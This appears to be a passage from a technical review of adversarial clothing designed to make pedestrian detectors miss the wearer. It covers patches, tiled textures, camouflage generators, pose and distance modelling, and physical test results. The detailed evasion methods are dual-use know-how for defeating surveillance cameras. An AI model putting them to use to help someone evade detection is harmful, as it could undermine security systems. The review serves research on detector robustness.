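| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.0% | 69.2% | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5% | 75.1% | 19.2% | 30.6% |
| YOLOv7 | 60.8% | 72.5% | 17.7% | 36.7% |

Guesmi and colleagues subtract these numbers from 100 and call the result a success rate. On YOLOv3-tiny, the 2021 patch's rate falls from 89.98% to 30.8%, while their own patch's rate falls by 8.9 points. These rates can't be compared with the share of frames in which a detector misses the wearer.

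The comparison also favours the new patch because it was optimised with creases and the older one was not. In another experiment in the same paper, the team included noise, rotation and creases when optimising a patch from an image generator. That patch reached 29.8% on YOLOv3-tiny, or 21.5% when allowed to look less natural. Both figures are much closer to DAP's 15.4% than to the older patch's 69.2%, so most of the older patch's collapse probably came from leaving such changes out of its design. The paper reports no version of DAP without creases, which would have tested this directly.

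In the small physical test, one man stood about 3 metres from the camera in each of the two shirts, moved back and forth and from side to side, crumpled the print on purpose and sometimes covered it with his hand. *DAP* claims 65% success against YOLOv3-tiny. It also reports that the print was visible in 92% of the frames in which the detector missed him. The 92% figure depends partly on how long he kept his hand over the print, and it is not a measure of how often the uncovered print would work.

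### Poses that nobody filmed

Fabric creases, and a raised arm or a bent knee also moves whole areas of cloth to new places and turns them away from the camera. Warping a flat picture simulates these changes poorly. Hu and colleagues (2023) projected their pattern onto a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, but kept the model in a roughly fixed pose. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) varied the pose.

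The paper uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a scene from video. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour and a density, and adding these up along the line of sight gives the colour of one pixel. A dynamic NeRF of a person also takes the body's pose as an input, so it can render that person in a pose that doesn't appear in the video. The colours of the clothes are stored in the network's weights, which makes them hard for a clothing designer to change. In the other dynamic models that the paper timed, changing the shirt took between about 15 minutes and 5 hours for one image.

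Li and colleagues therefore had the network output an address for each pixel instead of a colour. The address consists of a body part and two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, on a flat sheet of texture for that part. The program looks up the colour at that point on the sheet. To change the clothes, it only has to change the sheets, which takes less than half a second.

The team estimated joint positions from video of the wearer, added poses from a public collection and fitted a probability distribution to all of them. In each round of optimisation, the program draws 100 new poses from this distribution, along with lights, backgrounds and camera positions all around the body. It covers the texture sheets with repeated copies of the pattern and bends them with thin plate splines to imitate wrinkles, whereas Zhou and colleagues simulate the cloth physically. The program then lowers the detector's average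 confidence over all these draws, which extends expectation over transformation to the pose of the body. To do this, it adjusts the random noise from which an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces the pattern, rather than adjusting the pixels directly.

The digital tests show how much pose matters. The team tested several designs on Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, once with fixed poses and once with 1,000 poses drawn from the distribution. Both tests used a threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.1.

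| Pattern | Fixed pose | Varied poses |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, repeated over the body | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| 2023 outfit of Hu and colleagues | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| UV-Attack | 98.4% | 85.8% |

The 2023 outfit was nearly as good as the new one until the body moved. At the more common IoU limit of 0.5, the success rates for varied poses are 12.5% for the T-shirt pattern, 28.5% for the 2023 outfit and 92.75% for the new one. The 12.5% does not contradict the 57% that the T-shirt's designers reported for a walking person, because these tests dress a rendered figure in repeated copies of the pattern, which is not how the designers used it.

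Li and colleagues also checked that the result did not come from the image generator. Success on varied poses was 25.5% at the 0.5 limit when the design used the generator but only one fixed pose. It rose to 85.6% with poses taken from video, and to 92.75% with invented poses drawn from the distribution. Nearly all of the gain came from using many poses in the design. But the "unseen" test poses came from the same distribution as the design poses, so the test does not cover kinds of movement outside it.

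How much of the body the pattern covers also matters once limbs move. With the pattern only on the upper body, Fast R-CNN missed the wearer 23% of the time. Covering the arms too raised this to 47%, and covering the arms and thighs raised it to 84%.

For the physical test, the team made long-sleeved tops and trousers. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 85% with free movement, against 25% for the 2023 outfit, while its main results give 82% on Fast R-CNN at a threshold of 0.5. In a separate test of six settings, from a classroom to a street at 6 pm, success ranged from 92% to 98% on 100 frames per video, at distances of 1 to 5 metres. The team does not explain the differences between these figures or give a result for ordinary clothes. They criticise earlier work for using an IoU limit of 0.5, which overstates success, and test stricter limits digitally, but their main physical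 results also use 0.5.

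## Working from every side and at every distance

A chest print can work well when the wearer faces the camera from 2 metres away. Cameras in shops and streets also see people from the side, from behind and from much further off, and a design that still works when the fabric creases can fail in all of these views. Viewing angle and distance are separate problems, and designers have made more progress on viewing angle.

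### Why a chest print fails when the wearer turns

On a torso modelled as a cylinder 32 centimetres across, a print 30 centimetres wide on the front looks about 26 centimetres wide from straight ahead. When the wearer turns by 60 degrees, about a fifth of the print disappears round the side, and the rest looks 14 centimetres wide. At 90 degrees, half of it is out of sight and the other half looks 6.5 centimetres wide. Hu and colleagues named this the "segment-missing" problem in their 2022 paper. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is why most physical tests of single patches use the front view.

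Covering the whole shirt with copies of the print keeps plenty of pattern in view from every side, but the camera rarely sees one complete copy in the middle of the body. More often it sees the right half of one copy next to the left half of another. The print was optimised to lower the detector's score as a whole image, with its parts in a fixed arrangement, so the rearranged halves may not fool the detector.

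Hu and colleagues measured the loss by pasting patterns onto the Inria pedestrian photographs. They pasted some single patches whole. For the tiled versions, they pasted a piece of the same size cut from a random position, since a camera might see any part of the pattern. The table gives YOLOv2's average precision, which falls as the detector misses more people.

| Pattern pasted on the person | Average precision |
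|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Random colours | 0.963 |
| 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues, whole | 0.352 |
| Random piece of the same patch, tiled | 0.827 |
| T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, whole | 0.744 |
| Random piece of the same pattern, tiled | 0.844 |
| Random piece of the 2022 texture | 0.362 |

The 2019 patch lost most of its effect when the pieces came from random positions, although the artwork was the same. The T-shirt pattern was weak even when whole. The team attributes this to the pattern's designers having used their own footage instead of these photographs. The 2022 texture worked about as well in random pieces as the 2019 patch did whole.

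### Making every piece of the cloth effective

That texture is meant to fool the detector whichever patch-sized piece of it the camera sees. Hu and colleagues tried to do this by optimising a large image directly, improving a randomly chosen piece at each step. An image of 300 by 300 pixels lowered the detector's average precision to 0.606, but one of 900 by 900 pixels lowered it only to 0.855, which was slightly less effective than tiling either of the older patterns. Each step improved a piece of 150 by 150 pixels, which is a quarter of the smaller image and a thirty-sixth of the larger one, so the larger image probably needed far more steps.

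Their own method has two stages. The first trains a network, called a generator, that turns a block of random numbers into a pattern. Every layer of the network is convolutional, so it applies the same small calculation at every position. A block 9 cells square gives a patch of 324 by 324 pixels, and a larger block gives a larger cloth. Because the calculation is the same everywhere and the random numbers are all drawn the same way, a patch-sized piece from any part of the cloth is statistically like the patches the generator produced in training. If those patches fool the detector, pieces of the cloth should too, so the team only has to train a small generator.

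The training has to reward effective patches without letting the generator produce the same one every time. The paper starts by defining a probability for each possible patch $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-U(\tau)}}{Z}$$

Here $U$ combines the detector's average confidence over its boxes with a smoothness term, so patches that lower the confidence have a high probability, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The generator has its own distribution of patches, $q$, and training brings $q$ close to $p$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

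$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[U] - H(q) + \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the generator. The first term is the average of $U$ over the generator's patches, and lowering it makes them more effective. $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of variety, and raising it keeps the patches different from each other. The program cannot calculate the entropy directly, so it trains a second network to classify whether a given patch came from a given block of random numbers, which is possible only if different blocks give different patches. During this training the program also randomly changes the patches' size and lighting, and bends them with thin plate splines.

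In the second stage, the program keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the block of numbers to produce better cloth. A block large enough for several metres of fabric would be hard to optimise, so the team optimised a unit only 4 cells square and repeated it.

The generator needs at least 9 cells in each direction, so the program reads the small unit as if its opposite edges were joined. If the columns are numbered 0 to 3, a stretch of nine starting at column 2 reads 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2. The rows work the same way. Joining the left and right edges of a sheet makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a ring-shaped surface called a torus, so the team named the technique toroidal cropping. Every stretch of nine columns crosses two joins, so the program always optimises the unit together with its neighbouring copies. The generator also draws the finished cloth continuously across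 the joins, so the repeating pattern has no edges between copies.

Both parts of the method contributed. The detector's average precision was 0.470 with cloth from the generator using ordinary random numbers, and 0.664 with toroidal cropping applied directly to an image's pixels. Combining the two parts lowered it to 0.362. The ranking may differ on other detectors, since a later group that included two of the same researchers found the simpler pixel version more effective on YOLOv5.

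Repeating a finished patch leaves seams between the tiles. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) join the tiles by quilting, which means overlapping neighbouring tiles and cutting along a line where they differ little. Ordinary quilting ruined the effect of their pattern, so they made the cut avoid places where a small colour change would strongly affect the detector. In a digital test on YOLOv5, this raised the success rate from 82.8% to 84.6%.

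### Results by angle, detector and garment

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly in a circle 2 metres from the camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. They took 32 frames from each video, or 192 for each garment, and averaged the success rate over nine thresholds.

The T-shirt made from the new texture hid the wearer in nearly every frame, at almost any threshold, when the wearer faced the camera or turned fully away. It was weaker from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. The shirts with a single patch worked from the front but lost their effect as the wearer turned. On real shirts, tiling those patches spread some of the effect to other angles, but the success rate stayed below 50% at almost every angle.

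Larger garments worked better, and the dress did much better than the skirt. The paper's garment comparison lists 77.1% for the T-shirt, which matches the indoor result alone. The figure over all 192 frames is 74.3%.

The team also made T-shirts for three other detectors, using the same method each time.

| Detector | Random colours | Texture computed for that detector |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
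| YOLOv3 | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.0% | 85.5% |

YOLOv3 has three branches, for large, medium and small boxes. The medium branch supplied 62.8% of the boxes in the training photographs, so the pattern was probably best at defeating that branch. The people in the videos were too large for it, so the researchers shrank every frame by half before running YOLOv3. The 70.1% in the YOLOv3 row therefore applies to people whose size in the picture suits the medium branch.

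Later full-body outfits still work less well from the side. Zhang and colleagues filmed two people in a shirt and trousers with a computed pattern, turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera, and most of the detectors they tested were best at finding the wearer side-on. Outfits can also fail from other angles. Huang and colleagues tested from 3 metres with a raised camera, and their patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions, but their effect fell almost to zero in a few sectors behind the wearer.

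Wang and colleagues report better results from tiling. In their digital test on YOLOv5, repeating the 2019 patch over the whole outfit raised its success rate from 12.6% to 62.1%, and repeating the 2022 texture raised its rate from 39.1% for a single unit to 96.9%. Their own design scored 97.5%. Tiling an old patch therefore helps a lot, at least on a rendered figure, if the copies cover trousers as well as a shirt. The result also weakens the paper's comparison by angle, in which the 2022 texture scores between 39% and 52% from all six directions. Those scores are close to the 39.1% for a single unit, so the comparison appears to use the texture untiled, which its designers never intended.

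### What a distant camera can see

Hu's team also varied the distance from 1.6 to 7 metres. The T-shirt succeeded in 79.1% of frames at the shortest distance and in 25.7% at the longest.

The size of a detail in a picture, in pixels, equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the detail's real size, divided by its distance from the camera. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2-centimetre detail at 5 metres spans $1000 \times 0.02 / 5 = 4$ pixels.

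| Distance | 2 cm detail | 10 cm shape | Person 1.7 m tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 pixels | 20 pixels | 340 pixels |
| 10 m | 2 pixels | 10 pixels | 170 pixels |
| 20 m | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 85 pixels |
| 40 m | 0.5 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 43 pixels |

At 40 metres one pixel covers a square of cloth 4 centimetres wide and records roughly its average colour. If a shirt is printed with a checkerboard of red and blue squares, each 2 centimetres wide, the detector receives 16 pixels for each square at 5 metres and can respond to the edges between them. At 40 metres each pixel takes in equal amounts of red and blue, so the shirt looks plain purple in the picture. The detector may receive even less detail, because many programs shrink the picture first.

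Fine detail can help only at short range, while coarse shapes, several centimetres wide or more, affect the detector at every distance. This causes a conflict if the coarse shapes that hide a person at 5 metres differ from those that hide the same person at 40 metres. An optimisation that includes both distances then adjusts the shapes for the near view, partly undoes those changes for the far view, and may produce a pattern that is mediocre at both.

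Distance also complicates the calculation of the pattern. According to *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a close view of an object samples its surface pattern densely, while a distant view samples only scattered points, so the changes to the pattern calculated from the two views are inconsistent. To correct this, the paper extends each change calculated from a distant view to the points around it.

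### A pattern for near and far

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, tried to make one pattern work from about 4 to 40 metres. They argue that earlier designs failed at long range partly because what works up close conflicts with what works far away, and partly because the design programs simulated distance badly. The programs shrank the pattern to fit a smaller person, but a pattern photographed from 40 metres looks different from a shrunken copy.

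Their replacement, the distant image converter, changes the picture in three steps:

1. It mixes in the colour of the sky, because air scatters light. The colour becomes $I e^{-\beta d} + S(1 - e^{-\beta d})$, where $I$ is the object's colour, $S$ the sky's, $d$ the distance and $\beta$ a rate that depends on how hazy the air is. If $\beta d$ is 0.1, the result is about 90% object and 10% sky.
2. It blurs the picture as a camera does, first in the filter in front of the sensor and then in the sensor itself, where each element averages the light that falls on it. The blur is larger relative to the person when the person is further away.
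3. It imitates the automatic adjustments that cameras make, such as sharpening and contrast.

The converter has only 15 adjustable numbers, which the team set by printing 45 images on paper and photographing them at seven distances on five days. On test images, the converter's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance, while the error of plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

To reduce the conflict, the program gives the coarse shapes to the far view and the fine detail to the near view. It optimises in two rounds, the first mostly with distant pictures, which settles the coarse shapes. In the second round it uses mostly close pictures and minimises

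$$L = L_{adv} + \sum_b \sigma_b \,\lVert G_b(P_1) - G_b(P_2) \rVert^2$$

$L_{adv}$ is the usual loss, which lowers the detector's scores. $P_1$ is the pattern from the first round, and $P_2$ is the one the program is now changing. $G_b$ blurs a pattern by a given amount, which leaves only its coarse shapes, and $\sigma_b$ sets the penalty for changing those shapes. In the checkerboard example, the program may rearrange the red and blue squares as long as the shirt stays the same purple from far away. The program also applies smaller pieces of the pattern in close views, which makes it harder for those views to change the overall design.

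Cheng and colleagues first printed the pattern on paper, 72 by 50 centimetres, and had people hold it in front of a phone camera at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The detector was YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold and an IoU limit of 0.5. Averaged over the seven distances, the success rates were:

| Version of the program | Average success |
|---|---|
| Without the converter or the two-round method | 22% |
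| With the converter only | 65% |
| With both | 74% |

A random pattern scored 5%. Most of the gain came from the more realistic simulation of distance, and dealing with the conflict added 9 points. A digital test gives more direct evidence that the conflict exists. Of two patterns computed without the special measures, from different random starting points, one worked well at close range and the other at long range, with averages of 56% and 43%. The full method reached 73% in the same test. Simply increasing the random changes of colour and noise did not help. On real prints, the older T-shirt method fell from 22% to 10% with three times the usual strength and to 8% with ten times.

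An appendix gives separate results for eight further distances, and these are more informative than the average.

| Distance | Computed pattern | Random pattern | No board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The pattern worked best between 15 and 28 metres and failed more often than it worked at 5 and 9 metres, where most other designs do well. The 100% result at 50 metres is uninformative because YOLOv5 missed almost everyone at that distance anyway. Even so, the average over the first six rows is about 74%.

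The team then tiled the pattern with toroidal cropping, had tailors make it into shirts and trousers, and compared these with an outfit made by the 2022 pixel version of the method. From the front and back, over the same seven distances, the new outfit averaged 76% and the 2022 design 37%. From the side, the new outfit averaged 61%, about 15 points more than the 2022 design. Random and ordinary clothes scored close to zero from every side, so the side view alone did not make the detector fail on real people.

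The 76% depends heavily on the IoU limit, falling to 65% at a limit of 0.3 and 40% at 0.2. Cheng and colleagues traced the drop to YOLOv5 drawing small boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern. They regard the wearer as undetected in those frames, but an alarm that responds to any person box would still go off. Outfits for two other detectors, Deformable DETR and a version of RetinaNet, had no such shapes, and their rates fell by only 3 and 6 percentage points when the limit went from 0.5 to zero.

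### Distance tests since 2024

Many tests still cover a short range. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. Zhu and colleagues note that some earlier designs work only within 30 degrees of the front and at 3 to 6 metres. They tested their own outfit every 18 degrees around the wearer and every 2.5 metres out to 20 metres, and it remained effective throughout.

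Covering much of the body seems to help at moderate distances. Zhang and colleagues filmed people walking towards and away from the camera, which showed only front and back views. Their shirt and trousers had an average success rate of 99.2% against Faster R-CNN without any defence, and the rate changed little over the distances tested. When the wearer turned through all angles, success fell with distance on most of the detectors that had a defence.

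Distance tests need a control because detectors do worse on smaller figures whatever the clothing. In digital tests by Wang and colleagues, an outfit with a computed pattern hid a rendered figure in 95.9% of images at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres, while the success rate of random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. The computed pattern's advantage therefore fell from 79 percentage points to 29, a much steeper decline than in its own success rate. Clothing meant to fool thermal detectors also works less well at a distance. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), its effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres.

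Huang and colleagues found the opposite trend on some detectors. They filmed a person walking at distances of 5 to 30 metres from a camera mounted 5 metres up. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR detected the wearer fairly reliably at close range and less reliably at medium and long range, while YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave scores below 0.5 at all distances. Poor light shortened the range of reliable detection by 2 to 5 metres even for a person in ordinary clothes, and the patterned clothing shortened it further.

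## Making the pattern look like ordinary clothing

Covering the whole body with a computed pattern helps to hide the wearer from cameras at the side and back, but also makes them more conspicuous to people. The basic optimisation chooses colours only to lower the detector's score, without regard to how they look to a human viewer. *Naturally physical adversarial patch for object detectors* (Hu, 2021), a master's thesis, gives another reason why strong patterns are conspicuous. A patch covers only a small part of the image, so its changes must be large enough for people to see, whereas an attack that can alter the whole image can spread tiny, invisible changes over it.

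A loud print is a drawback for anyone who has to get past a guard as well as a camera, and many people who only want privacy would not wear one. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, a study of patterns for cars, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) distinguish attracting attention from arousing suspicion. Carmakers wrap test cars in dizzying patterns, and people who see them know that something is being hidden. Cars covered in anime characters are just as eye-catching, but people take the pictures for decoration. Designers of clothing that evades detectors likewise mostly aim for prints that people may notice but would take for ordinary clothing.

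### Searching among generated pictures

One way to keep a print ordinary is to let the program choose only among realistic pictures. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, did this with BigGAN, a network trained on photographs that turns 120 numbers into a picture of a requested subject. They requested a dog and adjusted the 120 numbers, rather than the picture's 49,152 colour values, to lower the detector's scores. (A different group, also with a first author called Hu, made the 2022 texture.)

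The generator learned from numbers in a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so it produces the most realistic images when its inputs are close to zero. The program therefore keeps the inputs within a set limit. A tighter limit gives a more convincing dog but a weaker patch. The team usually set the limit at 50, which is loose because numbers from that distribution rarely exceed 4.

The table gives each detector's average precision on the Inria pedestrian photographs. A lower figure means a more effective patch. The team computed a separate picture for each detector, while the 2019 pattern came from a single YOLO detector.

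| Detector | Generated picture | 2019 pattern of Thys and colleagues | White square |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 2.1% | 69.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.9% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.6% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 3.3% | 59.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5% | 39.4% | 65.4% |

The loud pattern did better on every detector, by 3 to 12 points. Hu, Kung and colleagues call this trade-off inevitable. They argue that a detector trained on a huge set of photographs has learned to ignore most natural variations, so the closer a patch comes to a natural image, the less it can disturb the detector. The loss in effectiveness varies a lot, however. In the digital tests of AdvTiles, the generated patch hid a rendered figure from YOLOv5 in 37.7% of images, while the 2019 pattern hid it in only 12.6%. The subject of the picture also matters. On YOLOv4-tiny, the dog left the average precision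 at 8.7%, a peacock left it at 25.2%, and anime faces left it at 34% to 40%.

Restricting the pictures made it harder to prepare the patch for real conditions. The team optimised a patch under rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering, all at once. When tested under the same changes, it lowered the detector's average precision to 60.4%, hardly better than the 63.4% for a patch optimised without them. The team suspects that the generator's range is too narrow to include a picture that works under every change.

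For the physical test, they printed the dog on a T-shirt at 30 by 40 centimetres and filmed the wearer about 2 metres from the camera, beside someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the wearer in 24% of frames in the laboratory and 43% to 44% outdoors. The *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) report another test, in which the detector found a front-facing wearer in 51% of outdoor frames and a turning wearer in 82%.

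Later groups used newer generators. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, because they found that earlier methods needed laborious tuning to produce patterns that looked natural and still fooled the detector. A better generator does not solve the problem of viewing angle. Covering a T-shirt with copies of the same dog's head keeps the pattern in view from more angles, but the shirt no longer looks normal, as it would with one dog on the chest.

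### AdvCaT: a camouflage made of movable points

People expect camouflage to cover a whole garment, so in 2023 Hu and colleagues computed a design that imitates digital camouflage, which is made of small rectangular pixels in a few colours. They call it AdvCaT, short for adversarial camouflage texture.

Digital camouflage consists of irregular patches of same-coloured pixels, each roughly a polygon. A Voronoi diagram is a simple way to draw polygons. Control points scattered over a surface each have a colour, and every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point. Moving the points changes the shapes of the polygons.

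A program cannot optimise that drawing directly. A tiny movement of one point usually leaves every pixel's colour as it was, and occasionally flips a pixel abruptly, so the program gets no indication of which way to move the point. Hu and colleagues replaced the hard boundaries with probabilities. For a pixel at position $x$, the probability of colour $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j} e^{-\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert / \alpha}$$

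where $b_{ij}$ is the position of the $j$-th control point of colour $i$. The factor $\alpha$ sets how soft the boundaries are. Suppose a pixel lies 1 centimetre from a green point, 2 from a brown one and 4 from a black one, with no other points near. If $\alpha$ is 1 centimetre, the pixel is green with a probability of 71%, brown with 26% and black with 4%. If $\alpha$ is a quarter of a centimetre, green rises to 98%. The program then averages these probabilities over small squares of neighbouring pixels, which smooths them further.

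### Choosing a colour without losing the gradient

Every pixel still needs one colour from the palette. Blending the colours according to their probabilities would give muddy shades that do not look like camouflage. Drawing one colour at random avoids this, but the draw is another abrupt step that the program cannot calculate through.

The Gumbel-softmax trick gets round this. For each pixel and each colour, take a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$. The colour with the largest value of $g_i + \ln p_i$ wins. This way of drawing selects each colour with exactly the probability $p_i$, and all the chance is now in numbers fixed beforehand. The program then replaces "the largest wins" with a weighted blend that strongly favours the largest:

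$$c = \sum_i c_i \, \frac{e^{(g_i + \ln p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k + \ln p_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $c_i$ are the palette colours and $\tau$ is the temperature. Take the pixel above with $\alpha$ at 1 centimetre, and let the random numbers be 0.5 for green, 0.8 for brown and 0.6 for black. The three values are then 0.02, 0.15 and −2.68, so brown has a slightly higher value than green, although green was more likely. At the temperature the team used, 0.3, the pixel is 61% brown and 39% green. At 0.05 it would be about 94% brown. The program uses the blend while it optimises, but the finished pattern uses only the colour with the highest value at each pixel.

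A pixel can thus take a colour other than that of the nearest point, which gives the pattern its speckled look. It also gives the designers a way to trade looks for strength. They made each random number a mixture,

$$u_i = (1 - \lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fixed}} + \lambda\,u_i^{\text{trained}}$$

in which the program may adjust only the trained part. With $\lambda$ at 0 it can move control points and nothing else. With $\lambda$ at 1 it can also push individual pixels towards whichever palette colour helps most. Success rose with $\lambda$, and at 1 the result no longer looked much like camouflage. The team settled on 0.7.

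Besides the detector's confidence, the loss includes a term that penalises placing control points of the same colour close together, which keeps the polygons from becoming too small. The choice of colours made little difference in digital tests on Faster R-CNN, where every combination the team tried succeeded in more than 97% of images.

Zhou and colleagues later reused this generator, but instead of scattering the points, they placed up to 600 per colour where that colour occurred in photographs of Southeast Asian-style garments. The optimisation then adjusts a layout taken from a real shirt, and they describe the results as realistic and visually plausible.

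### Warping cloth that has seams

The team dressed a three-dimensional figure, a mesh of small triangles, in the pattern. The flat pieces from the tailoring software suit printing but are a poor basis for simulating wrinkles, because edges that join on the garment, such as the sides of a T-shirt's front and back, may lie far apart on the flat layout. When the researchers slightly skewed the layout, colours from the back appeared on the sleeves, and the black space between the pieces appeared on the chest.

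They therefore made a second flat map on which neighbouring parts of the garment are always neighbours. A procedure they call zipping pulls matching seam points together until they coincide, while each triangle pushes back like a spring to keep its shape. This second map distorts distances, so nobody could cut cloth from it. The program uses both maps for each pixel of the rendered picture:

1. It finds where the line of sight meets the clothing, and the matching point on the tailor's map.
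2. It finds the same point on the zipped map.
3. It shifts that point with a random thin plate spline, the smooth warp used for the 2020 T-shirt.
4. It works out which triangle the shifted point now lies in, and finds the corresponding place on the tailor's map.
5. It gives the pixel the colour printed there.

The colour slides across seams as it would on stretched cloth. A second warp moves the corners of the triangles in three dimensions, which changes the shape of the body and garment as well as the position of the print.

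The team printed the pieces on fabric and had them sewn into T-shirts and trousers. Three men between 175 and 178 centimetres tall turned slowly in a circle 3 metres from a camera mounted at a height of 1.55 metres, once indoors and once outdoors. The team took 192 frames of each outfit and ran Faster R-CNN on them with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.1.

| Outfit | Frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer |
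|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0.0% |
| AdvCaT computed without the 3D warps | 19.3% |
| AdvCaT computed with the 3D warps | 85.9% |

The warps account for 67 percentage points, compared with the 20 that modelling cloth added to the 2020 T-shirt. The result was similar indoors (86.5%) and outdoors (85.4%), and success stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres.

In digital tests, versions computed for three detectors succeeded in 99.4% of images on Faster R-CNN, 94.5% on YOLOv3 and 88.8% on Deformable DETR, which has a different internal design. These rates are averages over 37 viewing angles. A random pattern succeeded in 1% to 6% of images.

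On Faster R-CNN, looking like camouflage barely weakened the attack. At an IoU limit of 0.5, AdvCaT scored 99.5% and the loud 2022 texture 99.98%. At a limit of 0.1, AdvCaT still scored 99.2%, but the texture fell to 21.7% because the detector was drawing confident boxes around parts of the figure. The generated patch of 2021 was weaker than the 2019 pattern in this test. With both tiled over the clothes, the patch scored 43.7% at the 0.1 limit and the 2019 pattern 72.3%.

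### AdvTiles: learning the tiles and their arrangement

AdvCaT optimises one large camouflage pattern, which gives little control over small areas. AdvTiles, the 2026 design by Wang and colleagues, instead assembles the camouflage from a set of small square tiles. The program optimises the image on each tile and chooses which tile goes where on the garment. The final version has 76 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. More tiles brought no further gain and took longer to compute.

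Each tile is chosen from 76 options, which poses the same difficulty as choosing palette colours. The program uses the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax trick. It draws the garment using only the winning tile in each position, but works backwards from the detector's score as if it had used the soft blend, so that it can estimate how a different choice would have changed the score. The detector therefore always receives a layout of whole tiles, which a printer could put on cloth, whereas AdvCaT's detector received partly blended colours during the optimisation. Besides the detection term, the loss has three weaker terms, which, judging by their labels, concern edges, diversity and seams.

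The figure wearing the clothes consists of Gaussian blobs instead of triangles. Each blob is an ellipsoid with its own position, size, colour and opacity. The renderer adds up the blobs along each line of sight, and this calculation is differentiable throughout. The team set a scale factor of 0.3 for the clothing blobs, presumably to show fine detail. The optimisation makes 800 passes through the training data at about 71.5 seconds each, which takes roughly 16 hours in total.

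The paper reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, a figure that appears to come from rendered images. On YOLOv5, where AdvTiles scored 97.5%, AdvCaT scored 73.6%. A separate comparison by viewing direction, again on rendered images, gave lower figures for AdvCaT:

| Direction | Random camouflage | AdvCaT | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24.0% | 49.0% | 98.3% |
| 45° | 14.1% | 19.6% | 97.3% |
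| 90° | 49.3% | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| 135° | 29.5% | 37.2% | 95.2% |
| 180° | 37.6% | 44.9% | 99.7% |
| 270° | 48.4% | 66.5% | 98.6% |

At three of the six angles, AdvCaT beat random camouflage by less than 8 percentage points, and it also scores poorly when the camera is high up. The comparison may be unfair to AdvCaT, whose patterns were computed for Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR. If the test used one of those patterns, part of the gap comes from the change of detector.

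AdvTiles also has a weakness that its success rate doesn't reflect. Only about 25% of the boxes that YOLOv5 still reported were in the right place, compared with 93% for AdvCaT. For every hundred people, the detector reported roughly two or three correct boxes and seven or eight wrong ones. A guard would probably ignore the wrong boxes, but software that counts people would include them in its total.

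The team also had real clothes made and filmed them indoors and outdoors, along with AdvCaT clothes and ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles succeeded in more than 90% of cases at most angles around the wearer, while AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which is reassuring because random camouflage had done surprisingly well on the rendered figure.

### Asking people whether it looks normal

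Designers usually test how natural a pattern looks by showing pictures to volunteers. Hu, Kung and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each. In the first, participants saw three generated patches among twelve older adversarial patches and voted for those that looked natural. One of the 2019 patterns got votes from 8.3% of participants, while two of the generated patches got 66.7% and 75%. The second survey mixed generated pictures with real photographs, and a photograph of a real dog got 100% while a generated picture got 62.5%. The team also had ten people rank five patches made with different limits on the generator's numbers, and the patches ranked as less natural fooled the detector better.

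In the larger 2023 survey, Hu and colleagues asked 93 people aged 18 to 57 to rate pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The shirts had the same cut and appeared in random order. AdvCaT averaged 4.89, well above the five other computed patterns, and two shirts with common textures averaged 6.08 and 5.05. The paper describes AdvCaT as close to the ordinary shirts, but its score was close to only one of them.

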